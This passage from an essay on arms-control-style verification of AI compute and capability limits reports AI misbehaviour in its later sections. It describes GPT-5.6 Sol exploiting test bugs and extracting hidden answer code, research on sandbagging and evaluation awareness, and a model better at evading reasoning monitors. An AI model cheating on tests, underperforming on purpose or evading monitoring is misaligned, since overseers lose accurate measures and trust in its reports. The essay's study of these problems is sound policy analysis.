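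Christopher Ford, a former official in the George W. Bush administration, made a similar calculation in *The “New START” Agreement* (Ford 2010). He wrote that the 60 American nuclear bombers counted as 60 warheads but could carry 1,136. With one warhead on each of the country's 786 ballistic missiles, the total would be 1,922, well over the treaty's ceiling of 1,550. Ford's example exceeds the separate limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, but a force within that limit could still have carried more than 1,550 warheads. With 60 full bombers and 1,490 warheads on its missiles, the United States would have had 2,626 weapons and counted as having exactly 1,550.

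This did not bother Ford much, since he thought transparency mattered more than the numbers. He objected mainly to the White House's claim of a one-third cut.

### The inspections stop, and then the treaty

Transparency failed first. After inspections stopped in 2020, the counts rested on what each government declared. Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, saying it could not let Americans into its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly wanted Russia's defeat in Ukraine, according to The Independent's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*. The data exchange also ended, so the United States no longer had a declared warhead count for each missile or a way to check one.

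The treaty allowed only one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year anyway, but Trump let them lapse on 5 February 2026. He called New START badly negotiated and asked for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". *No limits, no inspections* (Fox News, 2026) quotes Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, as saying that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was no longer appropriate. He had in mind China's build-up and Russia's shorter-range weapons, which New START never covered.

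No binding limit remains. On 11 February Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, told parliament that Russia would stay within the treaty's old limits as long as the United States did. Negotiators had reportedly discussed an informal six-month arrangement a few days earlier, but the Kremlin's spokesman said it was hard to imagine an informal extension in this field.

By Russian accounts, Washington never took up the offer. In July Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, accused Washington of choosing an arms race after it refused to observe the limits voluntarily, Vedomosti reported in *Рябков* (2026). The same month Russia's envoy in Geneva blamed American readiness to use a "breakaway nuclear capability", according to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026). He probably meant the ability to upload warheads. In November Russia and its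 allies formally expressed regret that nobody had acted on Moscow's proposal, and the Shenzhen declaration a week later did not revive it. The Korea Times reports that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with that declaration either.

The counting practice has ended too, which makes Lavrov's condition hard to apply. Russia can still use satellites to count American silos and submarines, but not to detect a crew adding four warheads to a Trident II. A ceiling on attributed warheads would have been easier to check under these conditions, because an analyst can multiply launchers by agreed numbers without visiting a site. However, START I also used inspections to check that no missile carried more than its attributed number.

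Höller (2026) notes in *Russia will uphold nuclear weapons limits of expired treaty, foreign minister says* that both governments now have to judge each other's compliance from intelligence alone. Estimates at the time of expiry put each side at about 1,700 deployed strategic warheads. This does not necessarily mean that either side had broken the 1,550 limit, since independent estimates may include bomber weapons that the treaty left out.

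Mackenzie Knight-Boyle, also of the Federation of American Scientists, fears that the two countries will return to "worst-case planning" and each add hundreds of warheads because it suspects the other of doing so. She says in NDTV's *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires* that both could do this quickly. In 2010, Kristensen had expected Russia to have almost no room to add warheads.

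## An agreed worst-case efficiency factor for declared training compute

New START's inspectors could count RVs because an RV is an object under a cover. Algorithmic efficiency is not an object, so rivals who wanted to limit effective compute would have to go back to START I's method and agree on a number. The following rule is a construction, made by carrying the missile method over to AI training:

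1. Each party declares the training compute, C, of every run.
2. The parties agree on an efficiency factor, A(t), which equals 1 on a reference date and rises over time.
3. Every run counts as C × A(t) of effective compute, however efficient its developer really is.
4. No run may count for more than an agreed ceiling, E.

The largest run anyone may declare is then:

compute cap = E ÷ A(t)

Suppose the ceiling is 10^26 FLOP and the factor has reached 10, which makes the cap 10^25. The rule would count a developer still using the reference date's methods as having ten times its real effective compute. The count would be correct for a developer whose efficiency had also grown to 10. A developer with an efficiency of 30 could reach three times the ceiling and still comply.

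Here 1 ÷ A(t) plays the role that RV weight played in START I's 40 percent rule, since better methods let a developer get the same result from fewer operations, much as lighter RVs let a missile carry more of them. But under the treaty, RV weights came from flight tests, and a missile's figure changed only if its owner tested a lighter RV. The efficiency factor would have to be negotiated and would change constantly. The parties would even have to agree on whether to use the factor from the first or the last day of a training run. Over a three-month run, a factor that grows threefold a year rises by about a third, and one that grows sixtyfold a year nearly triples.

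Forecasters already do this kind of multiplication. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms to estimate that effective compute grows about 10x a year. A forecaster can use a central estimate, but a worst-case rule needs a figure that a rival is unlikely to exceed.

### How fast efficiency has grown

The most cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of English text used to test how well a model predicts the next word. They then fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. They estimated that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. That is roughly a threefold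 fall each year. Progress in image recognition looks similar, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a halving time of nine months there, with an interval of 4 to 25 months.

The 3x figure covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. It is also less certain than it first appeared. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, reports that a recalculation with updated data gave a 95 percent interval of 1.5x to 64x a year.

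Word-prediction scores say little about what newer models can do, and most tests of newer models become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They then related each model's position on the scale to its training compute:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

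Here k is the gain from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Estimating k required models of different sizes trained in the same way, and only three families had enough data, all from Meta: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To match a year's improvement in b through compute alone, a developer would have needed exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, times as much compute.

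The result depends heavily on which model family is used to estimate k. Llama 2 gives 4x a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20x, and the full range is 1x to 50x. Ho and colleagues (2025) distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9x, with a range of 3x to 40x.

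The highest well-known estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. It estimates "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on an index that averages ten tests. For each of a series of scores, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them.

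The median line falls 16x a year, and an average using weights Scher chose by judgement falls about 60x. Individual lines range from 2x a year at one score to 30,000x at another. A reader suspected that two models known for using a lot of compute, Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, largely accounted for the result. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. Scher's overall estimate is 20x a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 200x.

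Catch-up efficiency is probably the most relevant measure for this rule, because parties to a fixed ceiling need to know how little compute it now takes to reach a capability level that somebody reached earlier. Efficiency at the frontier, where developers are trying to build something better than any existing model, matters more for forecasting what comes next.

More recent estimates mostly fall between these. Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 and 2025 papers, puts the rate at about 10x a year in the Epoch AI essay, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 50x, but says the guess might change from day to day. In 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and presumably sees its internal figures, guessed about 4x, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates from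 1.5x to 10x. It counts efficiency growth inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns in the field, because compute figures for models since 2024 are unreliable.

### Three years under a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP

A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would be close to the compute used in the largest training runs of recent years, which have probably passed that figure, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The table shows how the cap changes if the factor starts at 1 and grows at four of the rates above. The last column uses the chips from the earlier example, which each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or 10^21 in 29 days. At the start, a run at the cap would need 100,000 of these chips for 29 days.

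| Growth in A(t) per year | Cap after one year (FLOP) | Cap after three years (FLOP) | Chips needed to reach the three-year cap in 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3,700 |
| 6x | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 460 |
| 16x | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 24 |
| 60x | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 | Less than one |

At 3x a year, inspectors would still be looking for thousands of chips in the third year. At 16x they would be looking for two dozen, which would fit in a small room, and at 60x a single chip could reach the cap in 13 days. Even if chips did not improve, the cap would fall to a month's work for one chip in a little over six years at 6x, and in ten and a half years at 3x.

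This undermines the reason for counting compute, which is that large training runs are hard to hide. Lowering the count for a missile did not make its silo easier to hide, but raising the efficiency factor lowers the compute cap until a forbidden run is as easy to hide as a permitted one. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites estimates of efficiency growth from 3x to 60x a year, describes the same difficulty for any limit on compute. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, while dangerous training became possible on small clusters that nobody monitors. The problem comes from efficiency growth, not from the counting rule. If efficiency grows 60x a year, leaving the cap at 10^26 would not help, because permitted runs would soon far exceed the ceiling in effective compute.

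Errors in the rate also compound. If the parties agree on 3x a year and a rival's efficiency actually grows 6x a year, after three years the rival can run at the cap and have 8 times the permitted effective compute. If its efficiency grows 16x a year, it can have about 150 times as much. If the parties instead choose a cautious 60x and the true rate is 3x, after three years every run would count as 8,000 times its real effective compute, compared with a factor of 2.3 for the Minuteman III overcount that worried Lowenthal.

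Developers would also have to give up more each year under a strict factor. The compute behind the largest runs has been growing about 5x a year. A developer that started at 10^26 and kept to that trend would want a run of 1.25 × 10^28 after three years, about 3,400 times the cap in the most lenient row of the table.

One remedy is to set the factor one year at a time. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, recommend a mechanism for updating any threshold based on training compute. Annual revision would stop old errors from compounding if the parties learned enough each year to correct them. It would leave most of the initial disagreement in place, because the caps already differ by a factor of 20 after one year.

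The parties would have to bargain over the rest, and their interests would differ. A low cap on compute makes extra chips less valuable, since both sides have enough chips for the largest permitted run, and leaves the advantage with whoever has better methods. A country with many chips would therefore want a low factor, which allows a higher cap. A country with fewer chips but efficient developers might want a high factor, though it could hardly justify one without revealing how efficient those developers were.

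Daley (2026) describes a similar dispute over a number in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on arms control and AI. In 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each figure was a judgement about how much uncertainty a government would accept, not a finding from seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections. An efficiency factor would also be a judgement about acceptable uncertainty, but it would be based on worse data.

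### Gains that depend on the size of the run

The three-year caps are illustrations rather than forecasts. They are based on rates that researchers measured over a few years on particular tests, and there is good reason to doubt that the same rates hold for every size of run.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had produced the efficiency gains. They removed modern features from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. For most features, the increase was less than a factor of 2. They also compared the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one, so its advantage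 grew with the size of the run.

Extrapolating these results to 2023 budgets gave a total gain of 3,360x since 2012, or about 2.1x a year. The move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data accounted for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For very small runs of 10^16 FLOP, the gain over about a decade might have been only 20x.

If this is right, the rule should not use a single A(t) for runs of every size. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the same research as showing efficiency gains of 1.5x a year for small runs and 2.5x a year at the frontier. Over three years, these compound to 3.4x for a small run and 15.6x for a large one. A uniform factor would overcount small developers, and the lowest caps in the table would be too low, because they are calculated as if a run of 10^20 FLOP had benefited from new methods as much as a run of 10^26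 FLOP.

The choice of reference date also matters more than the simple formula suggests. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same improvement. Their efficiency grows 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't grow at all when measured against a plain transformer, because the improvement is then a constant factor of 2. Negotiators could therefore get a high or a low rate for the same models by choosing what to compare them with.

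The largest of these experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, so applying the results to real models requires extrapolating across several orders of magnitude, which Epoch AI calls heroic. The experiments also left out most improvements in data, which may explain much of the recent progress and might not depend on size in the same way. But the results make the highest rates look implausible over long periods. According to the Epoch essay, 10x a year would make the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than OpenAI's GPT-2, released nearly six years earlier, although the two designs are not very different.

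### Why a trend does not bound a rival

A negotiator could take the estimate with the best data, add a margin and call the result a worst case. This worked tolerably for throw-weight because RVs could not take up more than 100 percent of it, so for a given RV weight, a missile could carry at most 2.5 times the number that the 40 percent rule assumed. Algorithmic efficiency as a whole has no known limit of this kind, though some parts of it do. Cunningham and colleagues note that if the low-level code that runs on the chips is already 50 percent efficient, its efficiency can at most double. Other parts have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to.

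The published trends also underrepresent the most secretive developers, which a worst-case factor would need to cover, because they rely on models whose training compute outsiders know or can estimate. The statistical model behind the 3x figure assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that a meaningful part of the efficiency gains is proprietary and that efficiency also differs considerably between models from the same developer, so a government could not be sure of a rival's efficiency even after seeing one of its models. The same study gives some support to compute limits, since it attributes most progress at the frontier to larger training runs.

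A rival might also have started ahead. Setting A(t) to 1 on the reference date assumes that no developer was more efficient than the reference at that time. If one was already three times as efficient, it could reach three times the ceiling from the first day, and even an accurate growth rate would never correct this.

Progress can also come in jumps. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching from LSTMs to transformers made training about 77 times more efficient at 2017 compute budgets. A secret invention of that size would exceed a full year of growth in the factor, even at the 60x rate. To cover such an invention from the outset, the factor would have to start at 77 instead of 1. That would cut the first year's cap from 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, even though the invention might not come for decades.

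The rule might speed up the efficiency gains it was meant to allow for, because a developer that improved its methods would gain capability without using more of its allowance. Lowenthal expected a maximum-tested rule to create the same kind of incentive to fill missiles with warheads. START I prohibited more warheads than the attributed number and let inspectors look for them, but this rule would not prohibit an efficiency above A(t), which would also be hard to detect.

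A limit on individual runs would also leave room for algorithmic research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments, many of which could continue under the cap. But if the largest gains show up only in large runs, a low cap would make them harder to find and less useful. Gundlach and colleagues think limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. It is unclear which effect would be larger, and the parties would be choosing A(t) based on a period without such limits.

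### Capability from outside the declared run

Even a perfect value for A(t) would cover only the capability a developer gets from training compute. A model can gain capability from at least three other sources.

**Inference compute** is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they reply, and their answers improve as they use more inference compute. Both Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the early reasoning models gained as much on some tests as they would have from ten times the training compute. Daley gives this as one reason training compute cannot be a permanent measure of capability.

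Some apparent gains in training efficiency come from shifting computation to this later stage. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released about seven and a half months apart. The later model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, used roughly a tenth of the training compute and scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B. But it wrote much longer answers and cost more to run, despite being smaller. A party that declared both training runs would appear to have become about ten times as efficient, and the declaration would omit the extra computation used for each answer.

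**Distillation** means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of its training compute. Researchers normally count only the smaller model's compute, so distillation looks like an efficiency gain even though training the larger model also took compute. Researchers therefore disagree about whether efficiency estimates should include distilled models. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded the ones they could identify. Scher included them, reasoning that developers will use existing models to train new ones unless somebody stops them.

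Distillation would be a particular problem for a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP because models above it probably already exist. A developer could train a small model on their outputs and far exceed the capability the ceiling was meant to allow, with a declared run well below the cap. The parties could add the larger model's compute to the declaration, but then every model distilled from one of these would break the limit, however weak it was. They would also have to detect the distillation, which public information often does not reveal. As the Epoch AI essay notes, distillation does not by itself take anyone beyond the best existing models, so it mainly helps developers catch up.

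**Later fine-tuning** adds further training to a finished model, often on examples of a particular task. Other ways to improve a model after pre-training include giving it tools or better instructions. Epoch AI lists an estimate that a single technique of this kind often improves a model as much as a 5x to 30x increase in training compute would. The techniques can take little compute. Scher thinks training after the first stage used less than a tenth as much compute as the first stage for the great majority of the models in the sample, though Grok 4 used much more. If a developer declared 10^25 FLOP and later used another 10^24 for fine-tuning, the declared total would rise by 10 percent, while the model might improve as much as if the total had risen fivefold.

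Negotiators could raise A(t) to allow for all of this, but multiplying the separate gains would probably raise it too much. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested, including the move to transformers, the gain was 7.9x, whereas the product of the individual gains was 21.7x. They tested changes to training, so the figure for fine-tuning and inference could differ.

A model's effective compute can also rise after training, because better fine-tuning and longer reasoning can improve an existing model, while better methods for the main training run cannot. A model trained with exactly 10^26 FLOP on the reference date would comply with the ceiling that day. If its owner applied a new technique worth 5x a year later, its effective compute would rise to 5 × 10^26 FLOP without any new large run to declare. To catch this, the parties would have to recount old models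 as techniques improved, and some models that were legal when built would later exceed the ceiling.

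## Crediting AI models with the best results shown in tests

An agreed efficiency factor requires negotiators to forecast how fast methods will improve, whereas the maximum-tested rule for missiles relied on what a type of missile had already done in flight. Applied most literally to AI, that rule would credit a model with the highest capability it has shown in any test, regardless of how its owner normally runs it.

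A broader version would work like a type rule. If one model trained with about 10^25 FLOP had reached a certain score, every model declared at that level of training compute would count as having reached it. Nobody would have to estimate algorithmic efficiency, because the best result at each compute level would already reflect the best methods anyone had shown.

Under either version, the count would rise automatically whenever someone got a better score, including by finding a way to get more out of an old model. It would also include gains that a training-efficiency factor misses, since a test measures what a model can do after distillation, fine-tuning and long reasoning.

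Copies of an AI model are also more alike than missiles of one type. Two Minuteman IIIs could carry different numbers of RVs, but all copies of a model have identical numerical weights. A test result from one copy should therefore hold for the others, provided they run inside the same software, because the software can affect the result a great deal.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games for testing AI models. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games, and a model's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with them. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two top scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

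The model was the same both times, but the harness was different. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a harness is the software that surrounds a model and controls what tools it can use and what it remembers between requests.

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. It carries forward only the notes that the model selects from one move to the next, and the model's other reasoning is lost. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history of a long game so that the model can keep using it.

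| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If a treaty banned models that could score above 50 percent, Astra with the standard harness would exceed the limit at its three highest settings and stay within it at the other three. With the Provider Adapter, it would exceed the limit at every setting. Higher spending does not explain the extra points, since the 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 and the 62.7 percent run cost $26,098.

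A maximum-tested rule would clearly use the 99.9 percent score. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, but a worst-case rule must count the most a model can do, and any developer can switch on the features that the Provider Adapter uses.

A model's best result reflects only the methods people have tried. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has an official score of 30.16 percent. The makers of Strands Agents, an open-source harness, say the same model scored 99.95 percent with it and completed every level. That is a vendor's claim about its own product, but The Next Web reports that Opus 5 also completed every level with a harness from the chipmaker Nvidia. Under the 50 percent limit, Opus 5 would have become illegal when an outsider wrote better software for it, even though Anthropic had changed nothing. By contrast, a missile's count rose only if its owner built a new payload and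 flew it.

The score also has a maximum. Astra got at least 96.7 percent at every setting of the Provider Adapter, so a much stronger successor could hardly score higher, and the rule would count the two as equal. The parties would have to keep agreeing on harder tests and on how to convert old scores to new ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues' common scale for 38 tests might help with conversion, but someone would still have to choose the tests. The Next Web notes that on a broader index from the firm Artificial Analysis, Astra at first scored 61, the same as the model it replaced. Depending on the test negotiators chose, Astra could have counted as a huge advance or as no advance.

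### How many hours was GPT-5.6 Sol worth?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports a "time horizon" for many of them, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds on half of its attempts. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, on a set of software tasks. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task prohibited. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

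The result depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The first figure is about a day and a half of work, and the last is nearly seven weeks. The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because excluding the cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

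Applied literally, a maximum-tested rule would credit Sol with over 270 hours, about 24 times the standard figure. START I gives some support for generous counting, because it counted a bus's release manoeuvre as an RV even when no RV was released. But that manoeuvre was the skill being measured. A model that finds the answer key has shown that it can get round a test, which may be worrying for other reasons, but not that it can do seven weeks of programming. Counting the attempt as a failure can also be wrong, because the model might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut.

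METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. That seems reasonable for a nonprofit's risk assessment, but a treaty that required using the highest test result would need a rule for which results to throw out, and the developer would have an interest in what that rule was. METR also thinks that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the parties would have to agree on the wording too.

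Even without cheating, the scale is rough. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in this set that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty about human times included. The speed at which time horizons double changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons themselves were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A forecaster interested in the trend can tolerate that error, but it is a bigger problem for a ceiling on capability, which depends on the horizons themselves.

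METR has since moved to tasks that are harder to score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an update that November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. One task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Tasks like this are probably better evidence of what a model can do, but their scores are expert opinions. American and Soviet officials, by contrast, only had to agree on how many RVs a bus could release and didn't have to judge how good the RVs were.

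### Tests that nobody else can see

States had to test their missiles, and other states could see the tests. But an AI developer can test a model in its own data centre, where the test looks like any other use of the chips. The developer may not need a formal test, because its engineers can learn what the model can do by working with it.

If good results counted against a limit, developers would have a reason to keep them private. They could also publish results that were true but low. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how easily this could happen. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games. The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the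 record instead of cutting it, the score rose to 38.3 percent. ARC Prize wanted a simple harness that treated all models alike. A developer that wanted a low score could use the same settings and give the same explanation.

A government that tested a missile with fewer reentry vehicles than it could carry could not be sure that the full load would work. An AI developer can avoid this uncertainty by testing a model's full capability in private and publishing only a weaker test.

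The strongest model may also be one that outsiders have never seen. METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes the results. METR found that progress on Anthropic's own index of tests had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR explained that the new figure was higher because it included unreleased models. Leaving out those models made a modest difference to the trend, but it can distort a maximum more, because a maximum depends on the single best model, which in a fast-moving field is often still unreleased.

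### Models that do worse than they can

Deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) summarises research by van der Weij and colleagues, who found that leading models could do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while doing as well as before on general ones. The developer could arrange this. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report also considers the possibility of a model doing it unprompted.

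Sandbagging is hard to detect. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic ran a contest in which one team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify the underperforming ones. The second team could question the models, examine their internal workings and train them further, but could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the others.

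A model that chooses to sandbag would first have to notice that it is being tested, and the newest models often do. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that leading models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use with accuracy well above chance. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, two of China's best-known models, can also recognise tests. OpenAI says the ability grows with each generation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

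The evidence is mixed on whether noticing a test makes a model perform worse on it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings in a safety test and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and a false description lowered its score. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on its answers.

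Anthropic's own figures are harder to interpret. In 43 percent of the test conversations it examined for Claude Mythos 5.2, a reviewer with access to the model's internal workings linked the model's awareness of the test to a choice it made. The figure for earlier models was 32 to 36 percent. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company did not report how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour or in which direction.

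Much of this research concerns how well models behave rather than how capable they are. Models that secretly underperform on capability tests without being told to therefore seem a smaller problem for a treaty, at least for now, than developers that instruct their models to underperform. Giving such an instruction takes little effort, and a government could order a developer to do it.

### What outside testers would need

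Inspectors or independent evaluators could run the tests instead of the developer, and outside evaluations already take place.

METR's evaluations are much weaker than a treaty inspection. METR (2026) could use Claude Opus 5.5 over the internet for ten business days and ran five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit METR's text before publication, and METR said it was not checking compliance with any of the company's thresholds. OpenAI gave METR more access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including the model's unedited reasoning and a version without the usual safeguards. But OpenAI had to approve METR's post, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

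Reading a model's reasoning can expose sandbagging. METR judged that GPT-5 was probably not holding back, based partly on an AI review of the model's reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a checklist (*Progress Report June-August 2025*). This safeguard may not last. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

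Further training looks more promising. In the auditing contest, training a sandbagging model on one correct example of the task restored its full performance. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* describes a later study in which a two-stage method recovered 88 to 99 percent of the performance that a model had been trained to hide, even with a much weaker model supervising. In the contest, training sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement was weak evidence of sandbagging. This is not a problem for a maximum-tested rule, which counts the highest score a model can reach whether or not the model was hiding it. However, training requires some correct answers, and there may be none for the hardest tasks.

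Inspectors would therefore need to retrain the model as well as question it. They would also need the developer's best harness, time to build their own, a complete list of unreleased models, and the right to publish a score without the developer's consent. The list might be the hardest part, because a hidden model is only a file, and inspectors could not rule one out by looking, as they can when they check that a missile silo is empty.

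The review that METR, a nonprofit, carried out at Anthropic's invitation came closest to this. It covered training, computing power and unreleased models, and included interviews with staff. But Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers move faster. A team working for a rival government would want to see the same material, and the company would have far more reason to refuse.

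If the two governments agreed to such access, they would have less need for a presumption. Inspectors who can retrain any model and test it with the best available harness could record what each one does, much as New START recorded the RVs on each missile. Their results would have the same weakness Akhromeyev saw in inspections in 1987, because a better harness written the following week could raise the same model's score.

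## The EU AI Act and a draft treaty: compute used as a presumption of capability

Training compute is already the basis for judging a model in the European Union's AI Act and in a draft treaty by researchers at MIRI, with no need to forecast efficiency or wait for test results. The Act, which is law, presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is highly capable. The treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, because nobody can tell in advance which run would produce a dangerous model.

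### The 10^25 line in European law

The Act has rules for "general-purpose" models, which can do many kinds of task, and stricter rules for those that pose "systemic risk". Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

The European Commission's *Article 51* page has the law's text as of July 2026. A model belongs in the stricter group if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law treats compute as evidence of high-impact capabilities and presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has them. A model below that threshold can also have them, and the same duties then apply.

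The European Commission's *Article 52* page describes the procedure. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that its model will meet it. With the notice, the developer may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer bears the burden of proof, and if the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the stricter group. Guidelines from July 2025 require the argument to rest on what the model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). A developer presumably could not argue only that few people use the model.

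The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives reasons why a smaller model might pose such a risk, including wide reach and "scaffolding", meaning software like the harness that raised GPT-6 Astra's score. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

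Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible grounds. It sets no formula or timetable and doesn't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. The threshold would have to rise as the largest training runs grow if it is meant to pick out the leading models of the day, but fall as methods improve if it is meant to catch every model as capable as a 10^25 FLOP model was in 2024. The largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, so the current threshold already catches models well behind the leaders.

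### Arguing with a presumption

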